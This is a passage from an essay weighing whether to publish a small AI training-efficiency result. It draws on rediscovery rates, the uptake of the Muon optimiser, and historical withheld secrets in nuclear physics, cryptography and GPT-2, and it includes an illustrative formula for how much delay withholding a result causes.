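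Agents at rival companies may also resemble each other, since developers train their models on much of the same text. That would make simultaneous discovery more common for some results, perhaps enough to raise the average rate a lot, without making the rest any easier to find.

None of the rediscovery studies described here covers research by AI agents, so their rates don't show how large this effect is. To measure it, researchers could take training improvements published after a model's training data ended, give agents running that model the older code without internet access, and count how often the agents found each improvement.

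The university researcher could run a small version herself by giving an agent on her own computers the code she started from and asking it to reduce the training cost, without telling it where to look. If it found her change in 20 runs out of 50, she would have good reason to think a frontier developer's agents could find it too. If it never did, she would learn less, because a developer has better agents and can run them for much longer.

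## How far a published result travels, and who takes it up

A result that nobody else would have found still changes little if no developer would have used it. The university researcher's 1% saving can speed up frontier AI only if someone at a frontier developer notices her preprint, believes it, tries it on larger models and makes it work with the company's other methods. Most results fail at one of these steps.

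### Noticed, then believed

Researchers post more machine learning papers than any engineer can read, and which ones get attention depends a lot on luck. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, mention Neel Nanda's work on "grokking", in which a small network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training examples. The work circulated widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

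Some alignment researchers assume that nobody will care what they publish unless they get lucky. In one online discussion, a participant objected that the readers who matter are the few people already looking for a missing piece, and that those people do search obscure papers. The researcher who had defended the assumption largely conceded the point, but still guessed that publishing every insight needed for an advance, without an impressive demonstration, would shorten the time outsiders take to build it by only about 20%.

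The objection is stronger for a training trick than for theory, because engineers at frontier developers are already looking for ways to make training cheaper and would recognise hers from the paper's abstract.

They might not believe it, though. One of Leake's critics argued that there are so many ideas, and so little knowledge of which are correct, that busy researchers ignore other people's ideas unless they see strong experimental evidence or trust the person proposing them.

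Another critic, who had asked people with tested improvements to reconsider publishing, agreed with this argument but made an exception. It covers a better way to set a model's starting values, a trick that gets more out of the chips, or any other change to training that takes similarly few resources, if its finder has tested it in small or medium-sized experiments. The critic thought people rarely produce a tested improvement by accident, because testing takes deliberate effort.

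The 1% saving fits the exception. If she publishes it with her experiments, she gives away the scarce part as well as the idea.

Her experiments may still not persuade anyone. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, list ten optimisers whose inventors claimed they trained models 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. For eight of the ten, the claimed speed was twice that of AdamW. Wen and colleagues tested ten alternatives to AdamW, tuning every optimiser carefully, and found that none was more than 1.4 times as fast.

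Many inventors of new optimisers had compared them with a badly tuned AdamW. In a popular recipe based on GPT-3, changing only the learning rate, which sets how large a step the optimiser takes, made a small model train up to twice as fast. Careless tuning of the baseline can therefore easily produce a false 1% gain.

A real gain of 1% is also hard to see. Suppose that ten times as much compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 10%. Then 1% more compute lowers a loss of 2.5 by only about 0.001. If repeated runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.003, she would have to train more than 50 pairs of models before the average difference was twice its standard error. (The figures are invented, but a university would struggle to pay for 50 pairs of anything but very small models.)

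If a trick only makes the same calculation run faster, an engineer can check it in an afternoon by timing it. Google's faster matrix multiplication was one such trick. Others will believe the researcher's method works much sooner if it is also of this kind than if it changes how the model learns.

### Larger models

Wen and colleagues found that the best optimisers trained models with 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) 40% faster than AdamW, but models with 1.2 billion only 10% faster. If the researcher's 1% gain shrank in the same proportion, it would fall to 0.25%, and frontier models are far larger than 1.2 billion parameters.

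In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM and found evidence that the two improve at different rates as compute grows. They found little difference in rate for many other innovations, so the percentage gain from a small training change might well stay the same as compute grows.

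Her equipment could also mislead her, because a technique that helps on a university's eight chips may do nothing on a company's thousands. Another group ranked the new optimisers differently from Wen and colleagues, who attribute the difference largely to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. The other group's most thorough tests used batches of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which suit a handful of chips, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000, which suit a large cluster.

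A developer has to pay to find out whether her trick works at scale. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), checking an innovation at scale may take much more compute than its inventors used. On a $100 million training run, her trick saves $1 million at best. A trial at one-hundredth of that scale costs $1 million, and a fair comparison needs a second run without the trick. The developer could recover the money over several large runs, but a 1% chance that the trick ruins a $100 million run would cancel the whole saving.

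### How Muon got through

Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues released in 2024, is one of the few training improvements whose path into large models is mostly public. It treats parameters as grids of numbers and evens out the adjustment across each grid, whereas AdamW scales the adjustment to each parameter separately.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried the Muon optimizer on a model with 16 billion parameters. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that for this, Moonshot added weight decay, which stops parameters from growing too large, and rescaled the optimizer's adjustments to the parameters. Moonshot then released the model, along with copies saved during training.

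*Dion* (2025) predicted trouble for Muon on larger models. In a training run like that of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, part of Muon's calculation would take around 24 seconds per step, or roughly 280 days over about a million steps. But Moonshot used a variant of Muon for its much larger Kimi K2 in 2025, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the later models trained with it. Engineers evidently found ways around the problem or built models that suited Muon better.

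Smaller teams later adopted Muon too. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes how a team building Portuguese language models read about Muon's use in large models and ran its own pilot on 25 billion tokens. The size of the corrections during training varied much less with Muon than with AdamW alone (0.077 against 0.191 on the team's measure). The team then used Muon for most of the model and AdamW for the rest. The pilot measured how steady training was, not how much compute Muon saved.

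Moonshot's reports probably did more to persuade other developers than the original release, because they contained evidence that only a company with a large cluster could produce. If the researcher publishes, her trick may likewise spread slowly until a large developer tries it and reports that it works. A developer that keeps such a success quiet slows the trick's spread to everyone else.

The potential gain from Muon was also much larger than 1%. Moonshot claimed that Muon doubled training efficiency, although Wen and colleagues measured only about a 10% gain on their largest models. As late as June 2026, *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) considered it unclear when such methods beat AdamW, and found that Muon usually starts fast and slows down later in training. Developers accepted this uncertainty for a possible doubling in efficiency, but they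 have much less reason to accept it for a 1% gain.

Even a trick that works at scale may duplicate something the developer already has. Suppose that her chance of getting past each step, given that she passed the one before, is as follows:

| Step | Unknown author, thin evidence | Known author, strong evidence and code |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer notices the paper | 30% | 80% |
| The engineer believes it enough to test it | 20% | 60% |
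| It works on large models | 40% | 60% |
| It adds to what the developer already uses | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 1.2% | 14.4% |
| Expected saving on a $100 million run | $12,000 | $144,000 |

These percentages are invented, and the full saving would be $1 million. On these numbers, the effect of publishing seems to depend as much on how well she proves the result as on how large it is. AI agents could raise the first two chances considerably, since an agent can read every new preprint and test the promising ones on small models with little of an engineer's time.

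### From induction heads to hungry hippos

A paper can also help capability researchers who have no use for its methods. In 2022 Anthropic published a study of induction heads, small circuits inside a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. If "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a story, an induction head helps the model predict "Dursley" the next time it reads "Mrs". The study is interpretability research, which tries to explain how models work inside and which many people do to make AI safer. Hobbhahn and Chan record that two capability papers cited the study as a core motivation, and that the researchers who wrote them confirmed this.

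In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues looked for an alternative to attention, the part of a transformer that compares every word with every other. The computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text so far, but they were worse than transformers at language.

Fu and colleagues used two small tests to find out why. In one, based on induction heads, a model reads a string of symbols and has to recall which symbol followed a special marker earlier. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. The gap was smaller in the other test, which required a model to remember several pairs of symbols.

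Fu and colleagues then designed a layer, H3, to supply what was missing. One part stores recent symbols, another stores information for longer, and the layer multiplies signals together to compare symbols. H3 scored 100% on the induction test. On ordinary web text, it came within 0.4 points of a transformer on perplexity, a measure of prediction error, while earlier state space models had trailed by at least 3.4. A hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by one point. The researchers scaled such hybrids up to 2.7 billion parameters, which could generate text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

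The other paper, *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), built on H3 with a language model that uses convolutions, which combine each word with earlier ones through long learned filters. The researchers wrote that they could not have done the work without earlier research on how transformers work, including the induction heads study.

Neither design replaced the transformer, and people who discussed the case in 2023 mostly expected it to have little effect on when powerful AI arrives. But Dao and Albert Gu reused part of H3's design in Mamba at the end of 2023, and companies including AI21 and Nvidia have since released language models that mix Mamba layers with attention.

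The case shows that interpretability research can reach capability researchers within a year, but not that H3 depended on Anthropic's study. Fu and colleagues already knew that state space models lagged behind on language, and they also drew on earlier work on more efficient attention. The test with pairs of symbols was older than the study too. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that, apart from these two cases, very few capability gains had depended on interpreting particular networks, and that most had come from broad insights plus trial and error.

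### What the leading developers still publish

Anthropic shared the induction heads study although it generally keeps its capability research private. Other frontier developers have become similarly selective, announcing models with benchmark scores and safety reports but revealing little about how they train them. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method.

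Google DeepMind was more open until recently. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The report drew on interviews with seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). Google researchers had published the transformer in 2017, and every major language model developer went on to use it.

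Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind's rules made it especially hard to publish work that exposed weaknesses in products or revealed commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing. A training trick that saved 1% of Gemini's compute would be commercially valuable, so a DeepMind researcher who found one would have trouble publishing it under these rules.

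Moonshot and other developers that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, describe their methods in much more detail than closed developers do. This skews what outsiders can observe about how results spread. Outsiders know that Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon because their developers said so. A closed developer could have adopted Muon the week it came out, or rejected it, without outsiders knowing.

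### Who gains when the frontier is closed

Secrecy at the frontier makes the researcher's paper matter less in one way, because the leading developers may already have her result. They have more engineers and far more computers, and they don't announce most of what they find. The critic who made the exception for tested tricks also warned that this secrecy makes it easy for outsiders to overestimate how new their insights are.

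If the leading developers already know the trick, her paper mainly helps everyone else. Suppose a leading developer has 100 units of effective compute and a rival has 90. If only the rival learns something from her paper, a 1% gain raises it to 90.9, which closes 9% of the gap without moving the frontier. If the trick is new to both, the leader rises to 101 and the rival to 90.9, so the frontier moves and the gap widens slightly.

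When the leader already has the trick, publication should be less troubling to people who worry only about the most capable system, but it may be more troubling to those who worry about competition. The leader has less room to slow down when its rivals are close, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The rivals that catch up could be careless companies, but cheaper training also helps university laboratories, safety researchers and teams like the one building Portuguese models.

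She usually can't tell which case she is in. An open literature also doesn't always favour those who are behind, because a closed developer can combine every published result with its own private ones, while its rivals have only the published ones.

### Leaks without a paper

Results spread without publication when people change jobs. Nolan reports that the firm Zeki Data analyzed public information on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June, Noam Shazeer, who had co-written the transformer paper and was co-leading work on Gemini, left Google for OpenAI.

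A departing engineer may have to leave code and documents behind but will remember which experiments worked and which were a waste of time, which is the knowledge Leake's critics considered scarce. A 1% trick that takes one sentence to describe is also easy to remember. One of the university researcher's students could likewise take what they know to a developer by getting a job there.

Limits on publishing may even encourage researchers to leave. Zeki's researchers thought that DeepMind's stricter rules might have made it less attractive to scientists, and more of its staff did leave at about the same time. But current and former staff also mentioned better pay elsewhere, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public, so the rules might explain few of the departures.

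Products reveal some results much more readily than others. When a company releases a model with a new ability, competitors learn that the ability is possible and can study the model's answers. A 1% saving in training doesn't show in the answers, and its effect on the price is too small to notice. Open weights reveal a model's design but usually not how its developer trained it, so rivals would learn the method behind the saving only if the developer also described it.

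Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The estimate compares levels of capability, so it does not measure how long a technique stays secret. An open developer can reach the level that the best closed models had months earlier by buying more chips, training on a closed model's answers or finding different improvements, without learning any of the leader's techniques.

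A technique can take more than a year to spread, even when nobody hides it. Jordan and colleagues released the Muon optimizer in 2024, Moonshot used it for Kimi K2 in 2025, and GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 were trained with it only in 2026.

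## What happened when single results were held back

Unlike Muon's inventors, some researchers have deliberately withheld their results, and in a few cases historians know who else found them and when. The best-documented cases come from nuclear physics, code-breaking and, in 2019, AI. All of them involved results much bigger than a 1% saving in training, so they are better evidence about what makes a secret last than about how much withholding her result would matter.

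### Graphite and the German reactor

Physicists learned in January 1939 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, the new neutrons could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, and perhaps make a bomb possible. On 2 February, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would cable if they agreed to. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), no cable came for weeks. The French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported that fission does release neutrons.

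Szilard and Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, had just found the same thing. Szilard's circle tried to withhold the next result, the number of neutrons per fission. By early April they had won over Niels Bohr, leading British physicists and a group in Washington, but Joliot-Curie refused. He disliked secrecy, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing research money if somebody else published first. A muddled American press release had also convinced him that the news was already out. On 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). His refusal defeated everyone else's restraint, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

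Weart blames the April paper for setting off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. But the March paper may also have helped start the German one. According to *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (2023), the head of research at the German army's ordnance office told his staff to collect everything on fission as soon as the March paper had made a chain reaction look possible. The French had published that paper before anyone had definitely asked them not to.

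Szilard had more success a year later. A reactor that runs on ordinary uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which is rare. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons and got a very low figure. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the figure secret when a senior colleague, George Pegram, also asked him to.

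In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made their own measurement in Heidelberg and got more than twice Fermi's figure. Germany gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Publication could also have redirected the British, French and Soviet groups, which had passed over carbon too.

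Later research makes the figure look less decisive. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements. The usual unit is the millibarn, and a higher number means that carbon absorbs more neutrons:

| Source of the figure | Absorption by carbon, in millibarns |
|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg's theoretical prediction, 1939 | 3.0 |
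| Anderson and Fermi, April 1940 | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | 7.5, give or take 1 |
| American repeat measurement, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern value | about 3.2 |
| Highest value at which a reactor could work, by a German calculation of 1940 | 7.8 |

Fermi's 1940 figure was nearly right, but Park and colleagues think errors in his experiment probably cancelled each other out. Both sides had also copied the same wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons.

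Bothe's main problem was boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can ruin graphite for use in a reactor. His sample contained the equivalent of 6.6 parts per million. The American graphites contained between 1.4 and 3.4, by Park and colleagues' corrected figures. Bothe had burned some of his graphite to look for impurities in the ash, but much of the boron escapes during burning, which nobody fully understood until the 1950s. Wilhelm Hanle, in Göttingen, detected the boron a few months later. Bothe apparently never heard about it directly, because the army sent reports only to those it thought needed them.

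The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but it considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. The cleanest graphite comes from petroleum coke, and Germany's supply from America had stopped in January 1940. The Americans got clean enough graphite only after learning, in the winter of 1941–42, about unusually pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil company.

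If Fermi's figure had been published, Bothe would have learned that Heisenberg's prediction was right and that something was wrong with his own sample. German physicists might then have looked for cleaner carbon in 1940, before the shortages got worse. But they would still have needed the coke, and the method of removing boron with chlorine gas dates from 1947.

Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) go further in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, calling Bothe's measurement "absolutely correct" and heavy water the right choice. This overstates the case, because Park and colleagues found that Bothe's figure was about a fifth too high even for his impure sample. Popp and colleagues also date the army's choice to May 1940 but attribute it to a measurement from January 1941. If May 1940 is right, the army chose heavy water about a month after Fermi's experiment, and a paper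 from Columbia could have affected the choice only if it had arrived very quickly.

The German project employed fewer than a hundred people and cost about a thousandth as much as the American bomb programme. Withholding the figure may have helped to keep Germany from using graphite, but it seems unlikely that such a small project would have built a bomb even with the figure.

Another secret from the same spring lasted only weeks. In late May 1940 Louis Turner, at Princeton, wrote a paper predicting that a reactor would turn common uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to hold the paper back. On 15 June two physicists at Berkeley, who hadn't noticed the connection with fission, published the first step of the process. German scientists read their article, and Popp and colleagues argue that anyone who knew the theory of the time could have worked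 out the rest. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard, had already begun setting up a committee to vet fission papers around the beginning of June. Protests against the Berkeley article helped settle the argument in favour of secrecy, and within weeks American physicists had stopped publishing anything sensitive.

### Public-key cryptography

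Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to have to share a secret key beforehand. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone in the 1960s thought this was unavoidable, and that nobody had any incentive to look for "something so clearly impossible".

Ellis changed his mind after reading a proposal in a wartime report from the Bell Telephone company. The person receiving a call would add noise to the line and then subtract it, so an eavesdropper would hear only the mixture. The two callers would need no shared secret. In January 1970 Ellis proved that written messages could be protected in a similar way, but he had no practical method for doing it.

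His colleague Clifford Cocks supplied a method in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it, and working them out from the product is extremely hard. A third colleague, Malcolm Williamson, described another method in January 1974. In August 1976 he described a simpler one that he had thought of much earlier.

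GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997. *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, an American government profile, records that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman knew nothing about it when they published the general idea in 1976. In November of that year they also published what was essentially Williamson's simpler method. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in April 1977 with RSA, a slightly more general form of Cocks's method. Outside researchers matched Ellis's result after about six years and Cocks's after less than three and a half. Diffie later accepted the British claim to parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

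GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to a working method. Ellis said he had to leave the search to others because his number theory was weak. Once Diffie and Hellman's first paper was in print, any mathematician who read it could join the search, and outsiders arrived at RSA about a year later.

The secrecy seems to have delayed public-key cryptography by a few years at most, and public researchers then took it further. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* points out that the British hadn't thought of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. It also claims they didn't see their invention as a way to avoid distributing secret keys. Ellis's history casts doubt on that, since it starts with the trouble key distribution caused the armed forces.

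### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that became an American national standard in 1977. By 1974 the design team had discovered a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith, who had been on the team, revealed this twenty years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

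The attacker has the target machine encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. DES repeatedly combines each message with parts of the secret key and passes the result through lookup tables. Both messages are combined with the same key, so its effect cancels out when the attacker compares the two inputs to a table. The attacker then knows the difference between the inputs without knowing the key, and some output differences are much more common than others. By finding pairs of messages whose differences follow a likely path through the whole cipher, the attacker can work out the key.

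IBM chose its tables to make every such path unlikely. A given difference going into a table produces any particular output difference at most a quarter of the time, and any path has to pass through many tables. Ten tables at one in four each reduce the chance to about one in a million. The best attack that Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later found on the full cipher needed roughly 160 trillion chosen messages.

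IBM published DES in full but withheld the reasons for its design. The team had talked to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes for the United States, and decided that explaining them would reveal an attack that worked on many other ciphers. Outsiders suspected that IBM had built in a hidden weakness.

Rediscovery took fourteen to sixteen years, depending on what counts as rediscovery. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a simple version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher, and Biham and Shamir began their own investigation. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir's papers came out soon afterwards. A constant yearly chance of rediscovery fits this history poorly, because nobody published anything close for more than a decade and then several people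 found the method or parts of it at about the same time.

Meanwhile, other designers worked without this knowledge. Biham and Shamir wrote in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that designers had based the many ciphers that followed DES on ad hoc arguments. Some of those ciphers, including FEAL, turned out to be vulnerable to the attack. The NSA may have gained years of easier code-breaking, but no public record shows how much.

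Coppersmith had a reason to present IBM's silence in a good light, since he wanted to dispel the suspicion that DES had a hidden weakness. Still, his claim that the designers knew about the attack by 1974 is believable. The tables in DES resist it much better than randomly chosen ones would, which is hard to explain if the designers didn't know about it.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better Language Models* announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would misuse the model, such as by mass-producing fake news, so it withheld the full model and published a technical paper and a much smaller version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019), the company then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August. The full model came out in November.

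Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained and released their own model of the same size as GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI's announcement. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues observed that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) report in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the students wanted to show how easily a malicious group could do the same. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 and chose not to release his version, but this couldn't keep such a model from the public once the Brown students had released theirs.

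OpenAI gained some months to study misuse with outside partners. Withholding its training text also led graduate students at Brown University to write software to collect a similar dataset. Brown's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reported that people were still downloading the students' dataset almost 500,000 times a month four years later.

OpenAI withheld the whole GPT-2 model, but it had built the model by published methods. The students who reproduced it needed computing power, data and patience, and they could follow OpenAI's paper. People often cite this case as proof that withholding AI research is futile, but it doesn't show what happens when an idea or a minor result is withheld. Without a paper to follow, anyone who wanted the university researcher's 1% saving would have to discover it themselves.

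### Why some secrets lasted longer

The gaps range from weeks to well over a decade:

| What the finders withheld | How long before others had it | What outsiders knew meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Turner's route to plutonium | Weeks, for the first step | The theory needed for the rest |
| The full GPT-2 | 6 months | That it existed, and how to build one |
| Cocks's method | Under 3½ years | From 1976, that such a method might exist |
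| Ellis's general idea | About 6 years | Nothing, and most thought it impossible |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 14 to 16 years | The finished cipher, but not the attack |
| Fermi's carbon figure | Never, in wartime Germany | That the figure mattered |

The gaps were shortest for results that outsiders already knew, or nearly knew, how to reach. OpenAI had described GPT-2 publicly, so the students only had to decide that copying it was worth the effort. Nobody outside GCHQ had a comparable hint about public-key cryptography before 1976.

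The number of people looking also mattered, but even a few can soon duplicate a result if they have all just heard the same news. Weart found that only two groups in the world were doing the difficult experiment on fission neutrons in early 1939, and they got the answer within weeks of each other. IBM's secret was probably safer because most professional code-breakers worked for governments and couldn't have published the attack if they had found it.

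Fermi's figure stayed hidden for a different reason. German physicists knew what to measure, but their measurement was wrong. Within months Hanle found boron in the carbon, which gave them reason to doubt the result, yet the army still ruled carbon out. A wrong answer can protect a secret better than ignorance, because people who think they have settled a question stop asking it. The belief that codes always need a shared secret protected Ellis's idea in much the same way.

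If the university researcher says nothing, outsiders will have as little hint of her saving as they had of Ellis's idea. But many engineers are looking for such savings, while hardly anyone was looking for public-key cryptography in 1970.

She should also ask whether any developer might have already reached the wrong conclusion about her change. Suppose a developer once tried it with a badly chosen learning rate, saw no benefit and recorded that it didn't work. That developer is in Bothe's position and may not try again for years. Her paper would then make more difference than if the developer had never thought of the change, but only if the developer's engineers believed her over their own notes.

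### The secrets that never came out

These histories are a biased sample because they cover only secrets that came out, and a withheld result that nobody else finds usually stays hidden. Coppersmith explained IBM's silence after Biham and Shamir had made it pointless. Ellis promised that his history would mention only techniques that were already public, so he would have left out any other GCHQ invention that no outsider had matched.

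The average delay before known rediscoveries can be misleading. If an agency hides 100 results and each has a 5% chance of being rediscovered each year, outsiders will find about 64 of them within 20 years, after an average wait of about nine years. If the yearly chance is only 1%, they will find about 18, after an average wait of about ten years. A historian who hears only about the rediscovered results would see almost the same delay in both cases. But if people kept looking forever, the average wait for all 100 results would be 20 years in the first case and 100 years in the second.

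The record can also be biased the other way, toward results that stayed secret for a long time. If another group finds a withheld result within a month, the original finder may never mention it, and historians prefer long secrets involving famous people. Historians rarely record small results at all, so small results are likely to be missing from the record whether they were withheld briefly or for years.

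This problem affects captured archives less, because the people who kept the secrets didn't choose which ones to reveal. After the war, Allied investigators saved 394 reports from the German uranium project, many of them about routine measurements that are closer in scale to the 1% saving than public-key cryptography is. Park and colleagues used some of these reports to show how closely the two sides' work matched. Fermi and Bothe burned their graphite within two weeks of each other in January 1941, and neither accounted for the missing impurities. Szilard and Hanle then independently suggested that boron had escaped as vapour. If somebody counted how many of the 394 reports had an American counterpart, and how many months apart they were, the count would include results that only one side found.

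## How many days one small result could be worth

Even if nobody else ever finds the university researcher's 1% saving, withholding it delays AI only for as long as developers need to gain 1% in other ways. The formula below turns that time into days. It is an illustration constructed here, not a published model:

days of delay = a × 365 × ln(1 + g) / ln(G) × e^(−hT)

The efficiency gain is g, and G is the factor by which effective compute at the frontier grows each year, so ln g / ln G is the fraction of a year the frontier takes to grow by a factor of g. The share of the frontier that would adopt the published result is a. T is the number of years until AI reaches the capability level that matters, such as the level at which it becomes dangerous, and h is the yearly rate at which others find the same result or a substitute. The last term, e^(−hT), is the chance that nobody has found either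 by then. If somebody has, developers will have the same effective compute then whether or not she published, so withholding the result causes no delay.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If better algorithms and data add a factor of three, G is 15. Suppose also that every frontier developer would use her result and nobody else would ever supply it. Withholding a 1% gain would then cause a delay of at most 365 × 0.00995 / 2.708, or 1.34 days. For a 10% gain, the maximum is about 13 days.

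Rediscovery and substitution lower the figure, especially if the date that matters is far off:

| Rate of rediscovery or substitution (h) | 1 year to go | 3 years to go | 10 years to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 hours | 32 hours | 32 hours |
| 0.1 | 29 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 0.5 | 20 hours | 7 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 | 12 hours | 1.6 hours | 5 seconds |

A rate of 0.1 means roughly a 10% chance in a year, and a rate of 1 means a 63% chance. With three years to go, Clancy's figure of 2% to 3% a year for exact rediscovery would leave about 30 of the 32 hours. The invented example, with a 10% chance of rediscovery and a 30% chance of a substitute each year, would leave eight hours.

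The eight-hour estimate still assumes that every frontier developer adopts the result. In the earlier example of a paper's path to a developer, also invented, a paper with an unknown author and thin evidence had a 1.2% chance of success. Using 1.2% for *a* cuts the expected delay to six minutes. With a known author, strong evidence and code, the chance was 14.4%, which makes the expected delay 70 minutes.

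The researcher won't know h, and using a middle value can make her underestimate the expected delay. If she thinks 0.1 and 1 are equally likely, with three years to go, the expected delay is the average of 24 hours and 1.6 hours, or about 13 hours. If she averaged the two rates first, she would get only about six hours. Almost all of the expected delay comes from the possibility that h is 0.1, meaning that hardly anyone else would find her result.

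### How fast the frontier moves

Growth in training compute is the better-measured part of G. Epoch AI's 90% interval is a factor of four to six a year, which would put the ceiling between 1.3 and 1.5 days. Spending figures roughly agree. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A dollar also buys about 49% more chip performance each year, so the computing power the two companies buy is growing roughly 4.5 to 6 times a year, though some of it goes to serving customers.

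The contribution of algorithms and data is much harder to measure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho collected estimates whose error bars run from a factor of about 1.1 to a factor of 300 per year. His own best guess was a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

One common method is to pick a level of capability and measure how fast the training compute needed to reach it fell across successive models. But few models have both a known amount of training compute and comparable test scores, so a single pair can produce an absurd answer. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 240 million times (5^12) in a year.

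MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that used the least compute to reach each capability level, and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This estimate is a poor guide to progress at the frontier, because a developer that is behind can train a small model on the answers of a larger one that already exists. Ho pointed out that training this way doesn't let the largest models reach new capabilities.

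At the low end, Steven Byrnes argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that changes to the core learning method, excluding the transformer itself, have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes counted better data separately and acknowledged having no experience training language models.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | G, if compute grows fivefold | Ceiling for a 1% gain |
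|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Byrnes, core methods only) | 6.5 | 1.9 days |
| 3 times (assumed above) | 15 | 1.3 days |
| 10 times (Epoch AI, Ho's best guess) | 50 | 0.9 days |
| 60 times (MIRI, highest figure) | 300 | 0.6 days |

These estimates differ by a factor of 46, but the ceiling changes only threefold because the formula uses the logarithm of G. Rediscovery and adoption matter far more, since plausible values for them cut the delay from 32 hours to six minutes.

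Slower growth makes each saving worth more time. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year. If training runs could grow no faster than that, G would be 7.5 and the ceiling would be 1.8 days.

### A few large steps and many small ones

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the changes that produced the measured gains in efficiency. They took a small transformer, altered one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5, and a handful approached or exceeded a factor of 2.

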